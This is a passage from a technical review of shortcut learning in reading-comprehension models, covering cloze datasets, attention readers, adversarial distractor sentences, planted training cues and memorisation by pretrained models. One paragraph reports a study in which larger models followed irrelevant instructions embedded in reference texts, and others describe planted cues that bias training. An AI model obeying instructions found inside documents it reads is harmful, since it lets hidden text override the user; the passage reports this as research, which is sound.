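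This explanation fits the formula. If "film" raises the match score of every nearby mention by the same amount, the wrong entity gains that amount six times and the correct one only once. The mistake therefore depends on two cues, a shared word and a high count. This is one hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. To find out, researchers could recompute the answers using each candidate's highest-scoring mention instead of the sum and count how many mistakes disappear.

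A frequency advantage matters most when two candidates match the question about equally well. An ensemble of Attention Sum Readers ranked the correct answer first on 74.8% of the CNN test questions and second on another 10.7%. So the correct answer ranked second in about two fifths of the ensemble's mistakes, although its score may have been much lower than the top candidate's.

Cui and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the answer's frequency, using names in the Children's Book Test. They included their own Attention-over-Attention Reader, which computes separate attention weights for each question word and combines them before adding them up over mentions. Both networks did well when the answer was the most frequent candidate, as it was in 1,071 of the 2,500 questions. (This is 43%, more than the counting rule's 33.5%, perhaps because of how Cui and colleagues treated ties.)

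Unexpectedly, both networks also did fairly well when the answer ranked below seventh. Cui and colleagues suspect that the networks prefer candidates with either very high or very low counts. Adding up attention does not explain why they would prefer rare candidates. The lowest ranks may contain too few questions for a reliable result, because so many answers rank first.

### A statement part and an entity part

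The Stanford Reader works only from the vectors **h**<sub>t</sub>, without a list of the places where each candidate occurs, so it has to learn from these vectors which entity each position is about. Wang and colleagues propose that training splits the vectors into two parts, one representing a statement and the other representing the entity that the statement is about. They call this "predication structure", because in logic a predicate is something stated about an object.

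In the Clarkson article, the vector at Tymon's marker might contain a statement part such as "is a producer whom someone attacked" and an entity part that stands for "ent193". The question has a statement part but no entity part, since the name is missing. A candidate's own vector **e**(*a*) has only an entity part. If *S*<sub>t</sub> and *E*<sub>t</sub> are the two parts at position *t*, *Q* is the question's statement part and *E*(*a*) the candidate's entity part, then the network chooses the candidate with the highest

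Σ<sub>t</sub> (*S*<sub>t</sub> · *Q*) (*E*<sub>t</sub> · *E*(*a*)).

The first factor measures how well a statement in the passage fits the question. In the actual network, this factor goes through the exponential in step 5. The second factor picks out the positions about the candidate. The two parts can lie along directions at right angles to each other instead of occupying separate entries of the vector.

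If the hypothesis is correct, the inner product **e**(*a*) · **h**<sub>t</sub> should be a positive constant wherever the candidate *a* occurs and zero everywhere else. Wang and colleagues measured this product in a Stanford Reader trained on CNN.

| Position, CNN development set | Average of **e**(*a*) · **h**<sub>t</sub> | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the candidate occurs | 10.66 | 2.26 |
| Everywhere else | −0.57 | 1.59 |
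| One word before or after the candidate | 2.32 | 1.79 |

The first two averages are 11.2 apart, while individual values typically differ from their average by only about 1.3 to 1.5, so the candidate vectors pick out their own positions very reliably. The test set results are nearly identical.

This means that blending and pointing lead to almost the same choice. If **e**(*a*) · **h**<sub>t</sub> equals a constant *c* where the candidate occurs and zero elsewhere, then

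**e**(*a*) · **o** = Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub> **e**(*a*) · **h**<sub>t</sub> = *c* Σ<sub>t ∈ R(a)</sub> α<sub>t</sub>.

The right-hand side is the Attention Sum Reader's score multiplied by a constant. With the measured averages and the attention weights from the example above, the Stanford Reader would score ent1 at about 5.9 and ent2 at about 4.2, so it would also choose ent1, the entity with six weak matches.

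Onishi and colleagues wrote that the Attention Sum and Gated-Attention Readers use the frequency of the answer, while the Attentive and Stanford Readers do not. The measurements suggest that at least the Stanford Reader also tends to use it. This may help explain why filtering Who-did-What did not clearly hurt one family of readers more than the other.

The measurements also make the February problem unlikely on CNN. If two markers each receive half of the attention, each scores about 5.0, while a third marker that doesn't occur at those positions scores about −0.6. The problem arises with ordinary words because the vectors of the months resemble each other. Entity markers share no meaning, and Wang and colleagues found that their vectors are nearly at right angles.

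The evidence for the entity part is strong, but any aggregation reader that does well on CNN should show the same pattern, because it can select the right marker only if that marker's vector responds to the places where the marker occurs.

The evidence for the statement part is weaker. To check that the question vector has no entity part, Wang and colleagues measured its cosine with the candidate vectors. A cosine of 0 means two vectors are at right angles, and 1 means they point the same way. The average was −0.03, compared with 0.22 between the question vector and the passage vectors at entity positions. But the cosines with the candidate vectors had a variance of 0.04, so individual values typically differed from the average by about 0.2. The plain cosine also leaves out the matrix *W* that the Stanford Reader uses to compare questions with passages.

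Neither measurement shows what the statement part contains. It might represent who attacked whom, or only that the word before the marker is "producer". The window network of Hill and colleagues also combines an entity with its context, since it stores each candidate with the two words on each side, but those four words don't amount to a statement. One way to distinguish the two possibilities would be to change "had sold" to "never sold" in a passage and check whether the attention moves.

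The averages also don't show whether the network works out who "he" refers to. If it does, a person's candidate vector might respond to pronouns that refer to that person. Any pronouns the software left in the text are in the "everywhere else" row, which covers 93 million candidate-position pairs, so a strong response at a small share of them would barely change the average. Measuring the pronouns separately would answer the question.

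### How entity markers help

Entity markers make the test stricter, but they also help the network answer. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the markers raised the Stanford Reader's score on Who-did-What from 45.8% to 64.5%. With the original names, the Attention Sum Reader scored 58.8% and the Gated-Attention Reader 59.6%.

The Stanford Reader needs a learned vector for every possible answer. If names are left in the text, it has to learn one for every word in the vocabulary, and the answer to a test question may never have been an answer in training. The CNN dataset replaces names with only about 550 markers, so each appears many times in training. The explicit-reference readers don't need answer vectors because they look up a candidate's positions directly.

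The entity markers also identify the candidate answers and which mentions refer to the same entity, so a high score on the CNN dataset is not evidence that a network can connect different names for the same person.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether hiding the names is necessary or the extra information is enough. Their "One-Hot Pointer Reader" keeps the names but adds five numbers to each passage word, one for each possible candidate. If the word refers to the third candidate, the third number is 1 and the others are 0. The network reads its answer from the last five entries of **o**. It scored 64.4%, almost the same as the Stanford Reader with markers.

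So hiding the names is not necessary for the improvement. But the pointer network both marks the candidates' positions and reduces the possible outputs to five, so the result doesn't show which of these matters more. Wang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by adding the five numbers to the input while keeping the full vocabulary as output.

### Adding cues as features

Wang and colleagues also gave their networks some of the cues directly. For each word, they added four features:

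- whether the word also occurs in the question;
- how often it occurs in the passage;
- how far into the passage it first occurs;
- whether the words around it match those around the placeholder.

These resemble features of the classifier that Chen and colleagues built. The table shows accuracy on Who-did-What.

| Network | Without features (%) | With features (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
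| Stanford Reader with markers | 64.5 | 69.2 | 4.7 |
| One-Hot Pointer Reader | 64.4 | 68.7 | 4.3 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 59.6 | 72.8 | 13.2 |

The features don't account for all of these gains, because in the runs with features, Wang and colleagues also used a better method for finding the names to mark as entities. They report elsewhere that switching from simple text matching to name-recognition software added about two points. If that was the change here, the features themselves added perhaps two or three points to the first two networks.

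The Gated-Attention Reader's gain of 13.2 points is even harder to interpret because the lower score comes from a run with the original names and the higher score from a run with markers. The gain therefore includes any benefit the network gets from anonymisation.

Dhingra and colleagues tested a single feature more cleanly by marking each passage word that also occurs in the question and changing nothing else. The table gives their results with fixed word vectors.

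| Test | Without the feature (%) | With the feature (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who-did-What, strict training | 68.0 | 71.2 | +3.2 |
| Who-did-What, relaxed training | 69.1 | 72.6 | +3.5 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 71.4 | 74.9 | +3.5 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | 68.0 | 70.7 | +2.7 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 77.4 | −0.4 |
| Daily Mail | 79.6 | 79.3 | −0.3 |

With this one feature and relaxed training, their network reached 72.6%, close to the 72.8% that Wang and colleagues got with four features, markers and the same training set. This suggests that frequency, position and matching context add little once the input shows which words occur in the question. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues describe a simpler version of the Gated-Attention Reader, which may have benefited more from the extra features and markers.

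Frequency and first position would plausibly add little on this test, because its filter suppressed those two cues but did not target word overlap.

Dhingra and colleagues give two possible reasons why the feature doesn't help on CNN and Daily Mail. Entity markers already give the network a hint about which words matter, and the larger training sets may let it learn on its own to use the overlap cue. The Stanford Reader's results favour the second reason. On Who-did-What, the model seems to gain a few points from the features even with markers, so markers alone don't make such features useless.

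A gain from adding a feature shows that the cue helps and that the network had not fully learned to extract it from the text. The lack of a gain on CNN is harder to interpret because the network may already use word overlap there, or may have learned something better that makes the overlap unnecessary.

### How later language models find an answer in a text

Wang and colleagues measured the vectors inside a network but did not change them. Researchers now often test such hypotheses by running a model on two inputs, copying part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

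Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this with nine language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models read lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answered questions such as "Who loves pie?" The researchers compared three ways a model might find the matching item in the list. The following pair of inputs distinguishes between the three.

| | List | Question | Correct answer |
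|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second input | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the model's internal state at the last word of the second input into its run on the original input. If the state contains a position in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it contains the name from the question, the model should answer "ale", the item paired with Ann in that list. If it points directly to the answer word, the model should answer "pie".

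The models use position, the word from the question and the direct pointer to pick an answer. A small Gemma model was also tested on longer lists, each with 20 groups of three linked items. Position largely determines its answers at the beginning and end of these lists but accounts for only about 20% of them in the middle, where the model relies more on the other two. A formula that combines all three has 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

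These models therefore keep track of which items belong together, using several kinds of information at once. Changing their internal state changes the answer, which is stronger evidence of a learned link than the averages from the Stanford Reader. But the main experiments use fixed sentence patterns in which the question repeats a word from the list. A model can answer by finding that word and its partner, so the results provide little evidence about questions that require more than this lookup.

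Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied how language models answer factual questions from a passage. They changed facts in the passages, for example by placing the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, so that a model could get the new answer only from the text. Then they replaced the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions, with output from a run on an unrelated passage and question. Replacing about ten heads reduced the average probability of the answer to below 5%.

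One of these heads put most of its attention on the answer's words in the passage. Basu and colleagues used such a head to show users where an answer came from. The head works much like the pointing in the Attention Sum Reader, although nobody built these models to point at answers. Its attention shows which words the model is copying, but not whether the model found them by understanding the passage or by matching a few words from the question.

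## Training and testing on deliberately altered data

To show that a cue causes a model's answers, researchers have to change the cue, keep everything else the same and see whether the answers change. They can alter the training data to see what a model learns when a shortcut is available, or alter the test data to see what a trained model relies on.

Most of the experiments in this section use span questions, which are ordinary questions whose answer is a stretch of text in the passage. A few use multiple-choice questions, and none use CNN/Daily Mail, the Children's Book Test or Who-did-What. The results apply to cloze tests only to the extent that the same cues exist there.

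### Matched pairs of easy and hard questions

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built two datasets from SQuAD in which every question has an easy and a hard version with the same answer. A model can answer the easy version using a shortcut, but it has to recognise a paraphrase to answer the hard one.

In the question-word dataset, the shortcut is to pick the only phrase of the type that "who", "when" or "where" asks for. Lai and colleagues reword each question by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They keep the reworded question only if at most 25% of its content words occur in the sentence with the answer. One question becomes "Who was named the most influential music girl?" The passage says that Forbes rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician, and later mentions a singer called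 Lisa. The hard version of the passage includes both women. For the easy version, software deletes the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only person left.

In the word-matching dataset, the shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The software rewords the answer sentence. The hard version contains only the reworded sentence, while the easy version also contains the original.

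The datasets have 7,072 and 8,514 pairs. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found 76 answerable. Of the 36 answerable hard questions, 30 required the paraphrase, so the labels are mostly right.

They then trained two models, BERT and the older Bidirectional Attention Flow network (BiDAF), on mixtures with 0% to 90% easy questions. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the score on hard test questions fell as the share of easy training questions rose. On the question-word dataset, BiDAF's F1 score on hard questions fell from 69 to 55, while its score on easy questions stayed fairly steady. (For span questions, F1 gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.)

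Each added easy question replaced a hard one, so with 90% easy questions, only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions were hard. Some of the drop may come from this shortage rather than from harm done by the easy questions. Training a model on those 630 questions alone would separate the two effects. But the easy versions contain the same paraphrases as the hard ones, so the model could have learned to recognise paraphrases from all 6,306. It evidently learned that skill much better from questions that required it.

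### Why training favours the shortcut

A model can answer the easy Beyoncé question correctly either by picking the only person mentioned or by finding the statement that means the same as the question. Training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, so only training on the hard version can favor the second, harder rule.

Suppose the shortcut solves every easy question and narrows every hard one to two names. If 10% of the training questions are easy, using the shortcut and guessing between the remaining names gets 55% right, and comprehension could add 45 points. If 90% are easy, the same method gets 95% right, and comprehension could add only five.

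Models also tend to learn the shortcut first. When Lai and colleagues trained BERT on only one version of the question-word dataset, it reached an F1 score of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps with the easy version and 350 with the hard one. When they blocked part of BERT's last layer, the model needed 96 of the layer's 768 units to reach a score of 91 on the easy questions and 384 to reach it on the hard ones.

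The learning curves for mixed training show the same order, with scores on easy test questions rising much faster at first. When 10% of the training questions were easy, the gap between BiDAF's easy and hard scores on the question-word dataset peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as its hard score rose above 60. When 90% were easy, its easy score settled at about 85 and its hard score barely changed over the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that too few questions remained unsolved at that point to make the model learn anything more difficult. The gap is only a rough measure of shortcut use, because the easy versions have fewer names to choose from, so any reader would make fewer mistakes on them.

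Some shortcuts are easier to learn than others. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on span questions that could be solved by any of three shortcuts: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence with the longest run of words matching the question, or picking the only phrase of the right type. They then tested the models on questions where only one of the three works. The models did best where the first-sentence shortcut works, although they had also partly learned the others.

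Shinoda and colleagues also measured how many bits it takes to encode the correct answers as a model learns to predict them. A lower number means the model learns faster. For BERT on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the figure was about 6,300 bits when only the first-sentence shortcut worked, and about 12,000 when only one of the other two did.

The same reasoning should apply to CNN. Of the 100 questions that Chen and colleagues sorted by hand, only 15 were both sound and too hard for their classifier, which mostly counts and matches words. A network that had learned those cues would gain little more from comprehension. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied the share of such questions in CNN's training set.

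The CNN dataset has much the same word-matching shortcut. It mostly lacks the question-word shortcut, because its entity markers don't show whether they stand for a person or a place. In the Children's Book Test, the word "Mr." before a gap gives a cue similar to a question word.

### Adding a misleading sentence to the passage

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) altered only the test passages. To the end of each SQuAD passage, they added a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One of the questions is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the answer is Prague.

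1. The software changes names, numbers or other key words in the question, so that it asks about someone called Tadakatsu in 1881.
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the real one, here Chicago.
3. It turns the two into a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Online workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that would contradict the real answer.

In the stronger version of the test, the software tries up to five such sentences on a model and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. This reduced the average F1 score of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4.

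| | Original passage | Random added sentence | Most damaging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |

Using the random sentence makes the comparison with people fairer, because choosing the worst of several attempts also counts people's ordinary mistakes. With the random sentence, BiDAF still lost about 30 points, while people lost about three.

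When the added sentence made one of the four main models fail, the model's wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. Models also failed less often when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage. Of the questions that an ensemble of BiDAF networks kept answering correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it failed on. Word matching would produce this pattern, because a repeated phrase makes the real sentence match the question better than the added one does.

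The added sentence is the only change, so this is causal evidence that words shared with the question can lead these models to a statement about the wrong person. A similar sentence would make the word-distance rule fail on CNN, but the size of the drop may differ there. Replacing Tesla in a CNN article means replacing an entity marker, and networks may detect a mismatched marker more easily than an unfamiliar name.

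### Shortening, scrambling and negating

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, split 12 datasets into easy and hard questions. They used BiDAF for questions with span or free-form answers and the Gated-Attention Reader for multiple choice. A question counts as hard if its answer isn't in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question and the model scores zero when the question is cut to its first two words. All others count as easy.

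The table gives F1 scores for the first three datasets and accuracy for the other two. The easy scores can be calculated from the published figures in the other columns.

| Dataset | All questions | Easy | Hard | Share that is hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 83.2 | 45.2 | 15.7 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 63.0 | 40.9 | 30.0 |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 76.6 | 2.6 | 36.9 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 84.1 | 4.3 | 62.4 |
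| RACE | 42.7 | 70.1 | 23.5 | 58.8 |

These drops overstate how much harder the hard questions are. On MCTest, the network scores 4.3% on the hard questions, while guessing among the four options would score 25%, because the network's own failures help define which questions are hard. A network that ignored everything after the second word would score zero on them. The MCTest network comes close to ignoring those later words, scoring 33.9% on questions cut to their first two words and 34.3% on full ones.

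Of the 12 datasets, QAngaroo is the most like a cloze test. Each question gives a relation and a name, such as "country of citizenship" and "Henry VI of England", and leaves a blank for the answer. Given only the relation, BiDAF scored 47.5, almost as high as with the full question. On questions like this, it apparently looked for a country without using the person's name. But Sugawara and colleagues judged 13 of 30 sampled hard questions unsolvable, so a low score there partly reflects faulty questions.

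In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT separately on five span datasets and altered the test questions and passages in several ways. The table shows F1 scores for three of the datasets. NewsQA's questions are about CNN articles, and this version of SQuAD includes unanswerable questions.

| Change to the test | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | NewsQA |
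|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 73.5 | 60.1 |
| Passage sentences in random order | 70.5 | 64.5 | 48.2 |
| Only the first word of the question | 22.8 | 50.3 | 26.3 |
| No question at all | 49.5 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| "Really" or a similar word added | 69.5 | 67.6 | 54.8 |
| Question negated, old answer still scored as correct | 2.0 | 68.9 | 52.3 |

On Natural Questions, the model keeps about two thirds of its score when it sees only the first word of the question. It scores 49.5 on SQuAD without a question, but for a different reason. It often responds that there is no answer, which is correct for many of the questions. Shuffling the passage's sentences is a weak test of comprehension, because a careful person could also answer many questions from one sentence.

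A low score is good in the last row because "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" should not get the same answer as "Who was the Norse leader?" Only the SQuAD model seems to handle this correctly. But 85% of the SQuAD training questions that contain "n't" have no answer, so the model could have passed this test for one shortcut by using another, treating "n't" as a sign that the question has no answer.

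Sen and Saffari also corrupted the training data by replacing 90% of the answers to answerable questions with random text. The SQuAD model still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, down from 78.5. They conclude that some questions must be trivial. That may be true, but the remaining 10% still amounts to thousands of correct examples, and the random answers contain no consistent pattern for the model to learn instead. On TriviaQA, the same change reduced the score to zero.

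### Testing on a different dataset

Researchers often test a model on a dataset it hasn't trained on, hoping that shortcuts will fail there. All five of Sen and Saffari's models lost accuracy in this test. The SQuAD model, for instance, scored 48.7 on Natural Questions and 41.1 on NewsQA. However, the datasets differ in style and passage length as well as in their cues, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models had used shortcuts.

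A model may also score well on another dataset without understanding the passages, because the same shortcut may work on both. Sen and Saffari found that more of their models answered a question correctly when it shared many words with its passage. When the question had no answer, though, more of them got it wrong if the overlap was high.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, measured how well tests on other datasets reveal shortcuts. They ranked models trained on SQuAD by how much accuracy each one loses on questions where a known shortcut fails, and compared this with rankings by ordinary test scores. The correlation between the rankings (1 if they agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.70 for scores on SQuAD itself but only 0.09 for scores on Natural Questions. They also trained RoBERTa on the other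 datasets and found that it mostly relied on the same shortcuts. After training on TriviaQA, it relied on them almost five times as heavily as after training on SQuAD.

For cloze tests, this means that success on both CNN and Daily Mail adds little evidence of comprehension, because word matching works on both.

### Planted and inherited cues in recent models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether dataset cues help eight language models on natural language inference even without further training on the benchmarks. They deleted all nouns from the sentences and calculated how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained:

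*R* = 100 × (*s*<sub>altered</sub> − *c*) / (*s*<sub>original</sub> − *c*),

where *s* is accuracy and *c* the chance score. Seven of the models answer directly, without written reasoning. They kept 36% to 70% on MNLI, where words such as "not" often give away the label, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. The eighth, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers, and it kept 43% and 38%. That result comes from one model and 400 examples per task.

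The models might have seen MNLI during pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made 368 new examples. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on new examples in MNLI's style than on ones written without its cues. This advantage reversed when, instead of the nouns, they removed the small words that carry the cues. Memory of the benchmark can't explain this pattern, so current models can use such cues when nouns are missing, but they may rely on them less when the sentences are intact.

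A recent kind of model can still learn a planted cue through further training. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested Coconut, a method that lets a model reason in internal vectors instead of words. The training data were multiple-choice exam questions, altered so that option C was correct 75% of the time. The share of wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%, but accuracy on the validation questions fell only slightly and would hardly have revealed the change.

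In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant instructions inside reference texts and found that larger models were often worse at ignoring them, with drops of up to 30 points as size increased. These models treat part of the text as a command, which is a different mistake from the one Jia and Liang studied, where models matched the wrong sentence to a question.

### Training methods that discourage shortcuts

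One remedy is to train on examples where the shortcut fails. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages that included misleading sentences. Its score with the most damaging sentences rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary passages fell by less than a point. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) reports that Wang and Bansal got much better results by varying where the misleading sentences appeared.

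The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in training sets of 4,000 or 5,000 questions. For the first-sentence shortcut, BERT did equally well on questions with and without the shortcut once 70% of the training questions contradicted it. For two multiple-choice shortcuts, the figures were 80% and 90%. Higher shares lowered scores on questions where the shortcut works.

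For word matching, at almost every share, BERT did better on the questions that the shortcut solves. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that rebalancing the data isn't enough in this case. Equal scores may be too strict a goal, since a question that repeats the passage's wording is easier for people too. Still, the result is relevant to cloze tests, where word matching is also a strong cue.

Reweighting keeps all the questions but gives less weight to those that a shortcut solves. Researchers first train a limited model that can use little but the shortcut. In a simple version, each question then gets a weight of 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability that the limited model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose *b* is 0.9 for 90 easy questions and 0.5 for 10 hard ones. The hard questions' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 36%, but the total falls from 100 to 14, so the model learns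 from much less data. A related method, product of experts, combines the limited model's predictions with the main model's during training, so that the main model gains little by repeating the shortcut.

Both methods work best when researchers already know the shortcut, and Ho and colleagues found little work on removing unknown ones from reading models. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested resampling and more elaborate methods against seven known SQuAD cues in *Think Twice*. The methods could reduce reliance on the chosen cue, but in many cases they also lowered scores on other datasets. Sometimes a model that relied more on the cue did better on other datasets, which makes sense if those datasets share the cue. Mikula and colleagues also warn that a method can narrow the gap between easy and hard questions just by making the model worse at the easy ones.

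Another approach rewards the steps a model takes as well as its answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer factual questions, where web search is useful, and mathematics problems, where it can run code. They attached a meaningless label resembling a web index entry to every factual question in training. When they later put the label on school mathematics problems, the model's rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%.

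The mathematics problems used in training carried labels that suggested code, but these had no comparable effect. The model had improved at the factual questions but hardly at the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues infer that a model learns to rely on a cue only where it has learned to use the tool well. The model acquired the skill and the shortcut together here, whereas in the experiments by Lai and colleagues shortcuts seemed to interfere with a skill.

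Yang and colleagues then had a second language model judge whether each tool use was necessary and deducted half a point for each unnecessary one. Searches on the labelled problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The method requires a judge that can recognise an unnecessary step, which is fairly easy when the step is a web search for an arithmetic problem. But a network that picks a name from a passage takes no visible step for a judge to assess.

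## Recalled text and familiar names in pretrained language models

Entity markers kept networks from answering CNN questions with outside information about the people involved. Most later tests leave names in the text, and developers now pretrain language models on much of the public web. The pretraining data may include facts about the people in a passage, an account of the event it reports or even the passage itself. A model could then fill in a missing name from what it learned in pretraining, and the counting and matching rules would not detect this.

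### ReCoRD

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) returned to CNN and Daily Mail articles to make 120,730 new cloze questions for *ReCoRD*. *ReCoRD* later became part of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

Each passage consists of an article's opening paragraphs and its bullet points, and the question is a sentence from later in the article with one name deleted. One passage reports a lawsuit claiming that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", a song by the band Spirit. The question is a sentence saying that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" "sound almost identical to significant portions of 'X.'" The answer is "Taurus".

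Zhang and colleagues used three filters:

1. They dropped any sentence that shares three consecutive words with the passage.
2. They trained a neural network called SAN on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until it had answered all 770,000. They removed the 68% that it got right.
3. Online workers answered the remaining 244,000 questions and got about half of them right. A training question stayed in only if one worker had answered it correctly, and a test question only if two had.

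The researchers then sorted 100 questions by hand. Seventy-five required common sense, and three required only recognising a paraphrase, compared with 41 of the 100 CNN questions that Chen and colleagues had sorted.

In 2018, the best network scored 45.4%, compared with 91.3% for people and 18.6% for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues had filtered the questions to keep only those that SAN got wrong, yet SAN scored 39.8% after they trained it on the filtered set. SAN may have learned more from the harder examples, but the filter may also have created reversed cues, as happened in Who-did-What.

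Two years later, models had closed the gap with people. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 answered 90.2% correctly after seeing 32 solved examples, and that the best model trained on the task scored 92.5%. The human score of 91.3% comes from questions that two other people had answered correctly, so these models match people only on questions that people find clear.

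ReCoRD is also especially vulnerable to recall. Its questions are sentences from published articles, so a model that has memorised an article has also memorised the answer. To guard against cheating with downloaded articles, Zhang and colleagues took 70% of the development and test questions from newly collected articles. But those articles were also on public websites, where later developers could collect them as training data.

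### LAMBADA

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected 10,022 passages of about 75 words from novels to build a test that requires reading more than the last sentence. The test-taker has to supply the last word of each passage, usually without a list of candidates. In one passage, the narrator enjoys a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water, and the missing word in the last sentence, "It almost made up for the lack of ___," is "coffee".

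The researchers first removed every passage for which any of four language models gave the correct word a probability of at least 0.00175. Two people in turn then had to guess the word from the whole passage. Finally, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and the researchers dropped the passage if any of them guessed the word. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people passed.

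This selection prevents guessing from local context but creates another regularity. The missing word occurs earlier in the text in more than 80% of the final passages, compared with less than 15% before the human filter. Almost half of the answers are names. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage is right 7.3% of the time, while none of the language models in the paper scored above 0.1%, although one scored 21.9% on unfiltered passages from the same novels. Paperno and colleagues acknowledge that standard language models were bound to fail, because the first filter had removed the passages such models could solve.

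Later researchers made use of the repeated words. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) uses a network that chooses a word from the passage by adding up the probabilities of each word's occurrences, as the Attention Sum Reader does. The network can't answer "coffee", which isn't in the passage, but when the answer is there, it has far fewer words to choose from. *Universal Transformers* (2018) calls ordinary next-word prediction the more challenging version of the test.

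GPT-2 scored 63.2% in 2019, when the estimated human score was 86%. GPT-3 scored 86.4% in 2020. About ten points of GPT-3's score came from solved fill-in-the-blank examples, which showed that the answer had to be a single word. Some of the earlier errors were therefore probably sensible continuations that didn't fit the format.

Researchers still use both tests to compare small or experimental models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) includes LAMBADA and ReCoRD, and *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) uses LAMBADA alongside cloze versions of SQuAD and other question sets. A 500-million-parameter model in *HobbyLM* (2026) scores 40.0% on LAMBADA, well below GPT-2's 2019 score, but GPT-2 had three times as many parameters.

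Scores are comparable only if researchers count answers in the same way. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports more than 80%, but its models had to predict only the last piece of each answer. Language models split many words into pieces, so a model that splits "Gabriel" into "Gab" and "riel", for example, would be given "Gab" and have to predict only "riel".

Paperno and colleagues chose unpublished novels so that general knowledge would be of little use. Their source was BookCorpus, which turned out to contain some published bestsellers. Google researchers later used the same collection to train BERT.

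### Asking a model for names from books

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, developed a cloze test to find out which books a model has memorised. They drew 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long, counting words and punctuation marks, and contained one person's name and no other names. They deleted the name, told the model that it had seen the passage in training, showed it two solved examples and required it to guess the missing name.

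The passages in this task should contain almost no information about the answer, unlike those in a reading test, which should contain enough to find it. One of the researchers tried the task without outside help and got no answers right. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, is right 0.6% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of names that three models restored in some of the best-known books.

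| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98 | 82 | 0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76 | 43 | 0 |
| *Frankenstein* | 65 | 19 | 0 |
| *1984* | 57 | 30 | 0 |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49 | 16 | 13 |

BERT's one success led Chang and colleagues to search BookCorpus, where they found *Fifty Shades of Grey* and other published novels.

GPT-4 scored much lower on most books. It restored 24.4% of names in the novels published before 1923 and 23.5% in science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% in bestsellers and 2.0% in English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. Scores were higher for books quoted on more web pages, with a rank correlation with Google results of 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both its copies on the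 web and its memorisation by the model.

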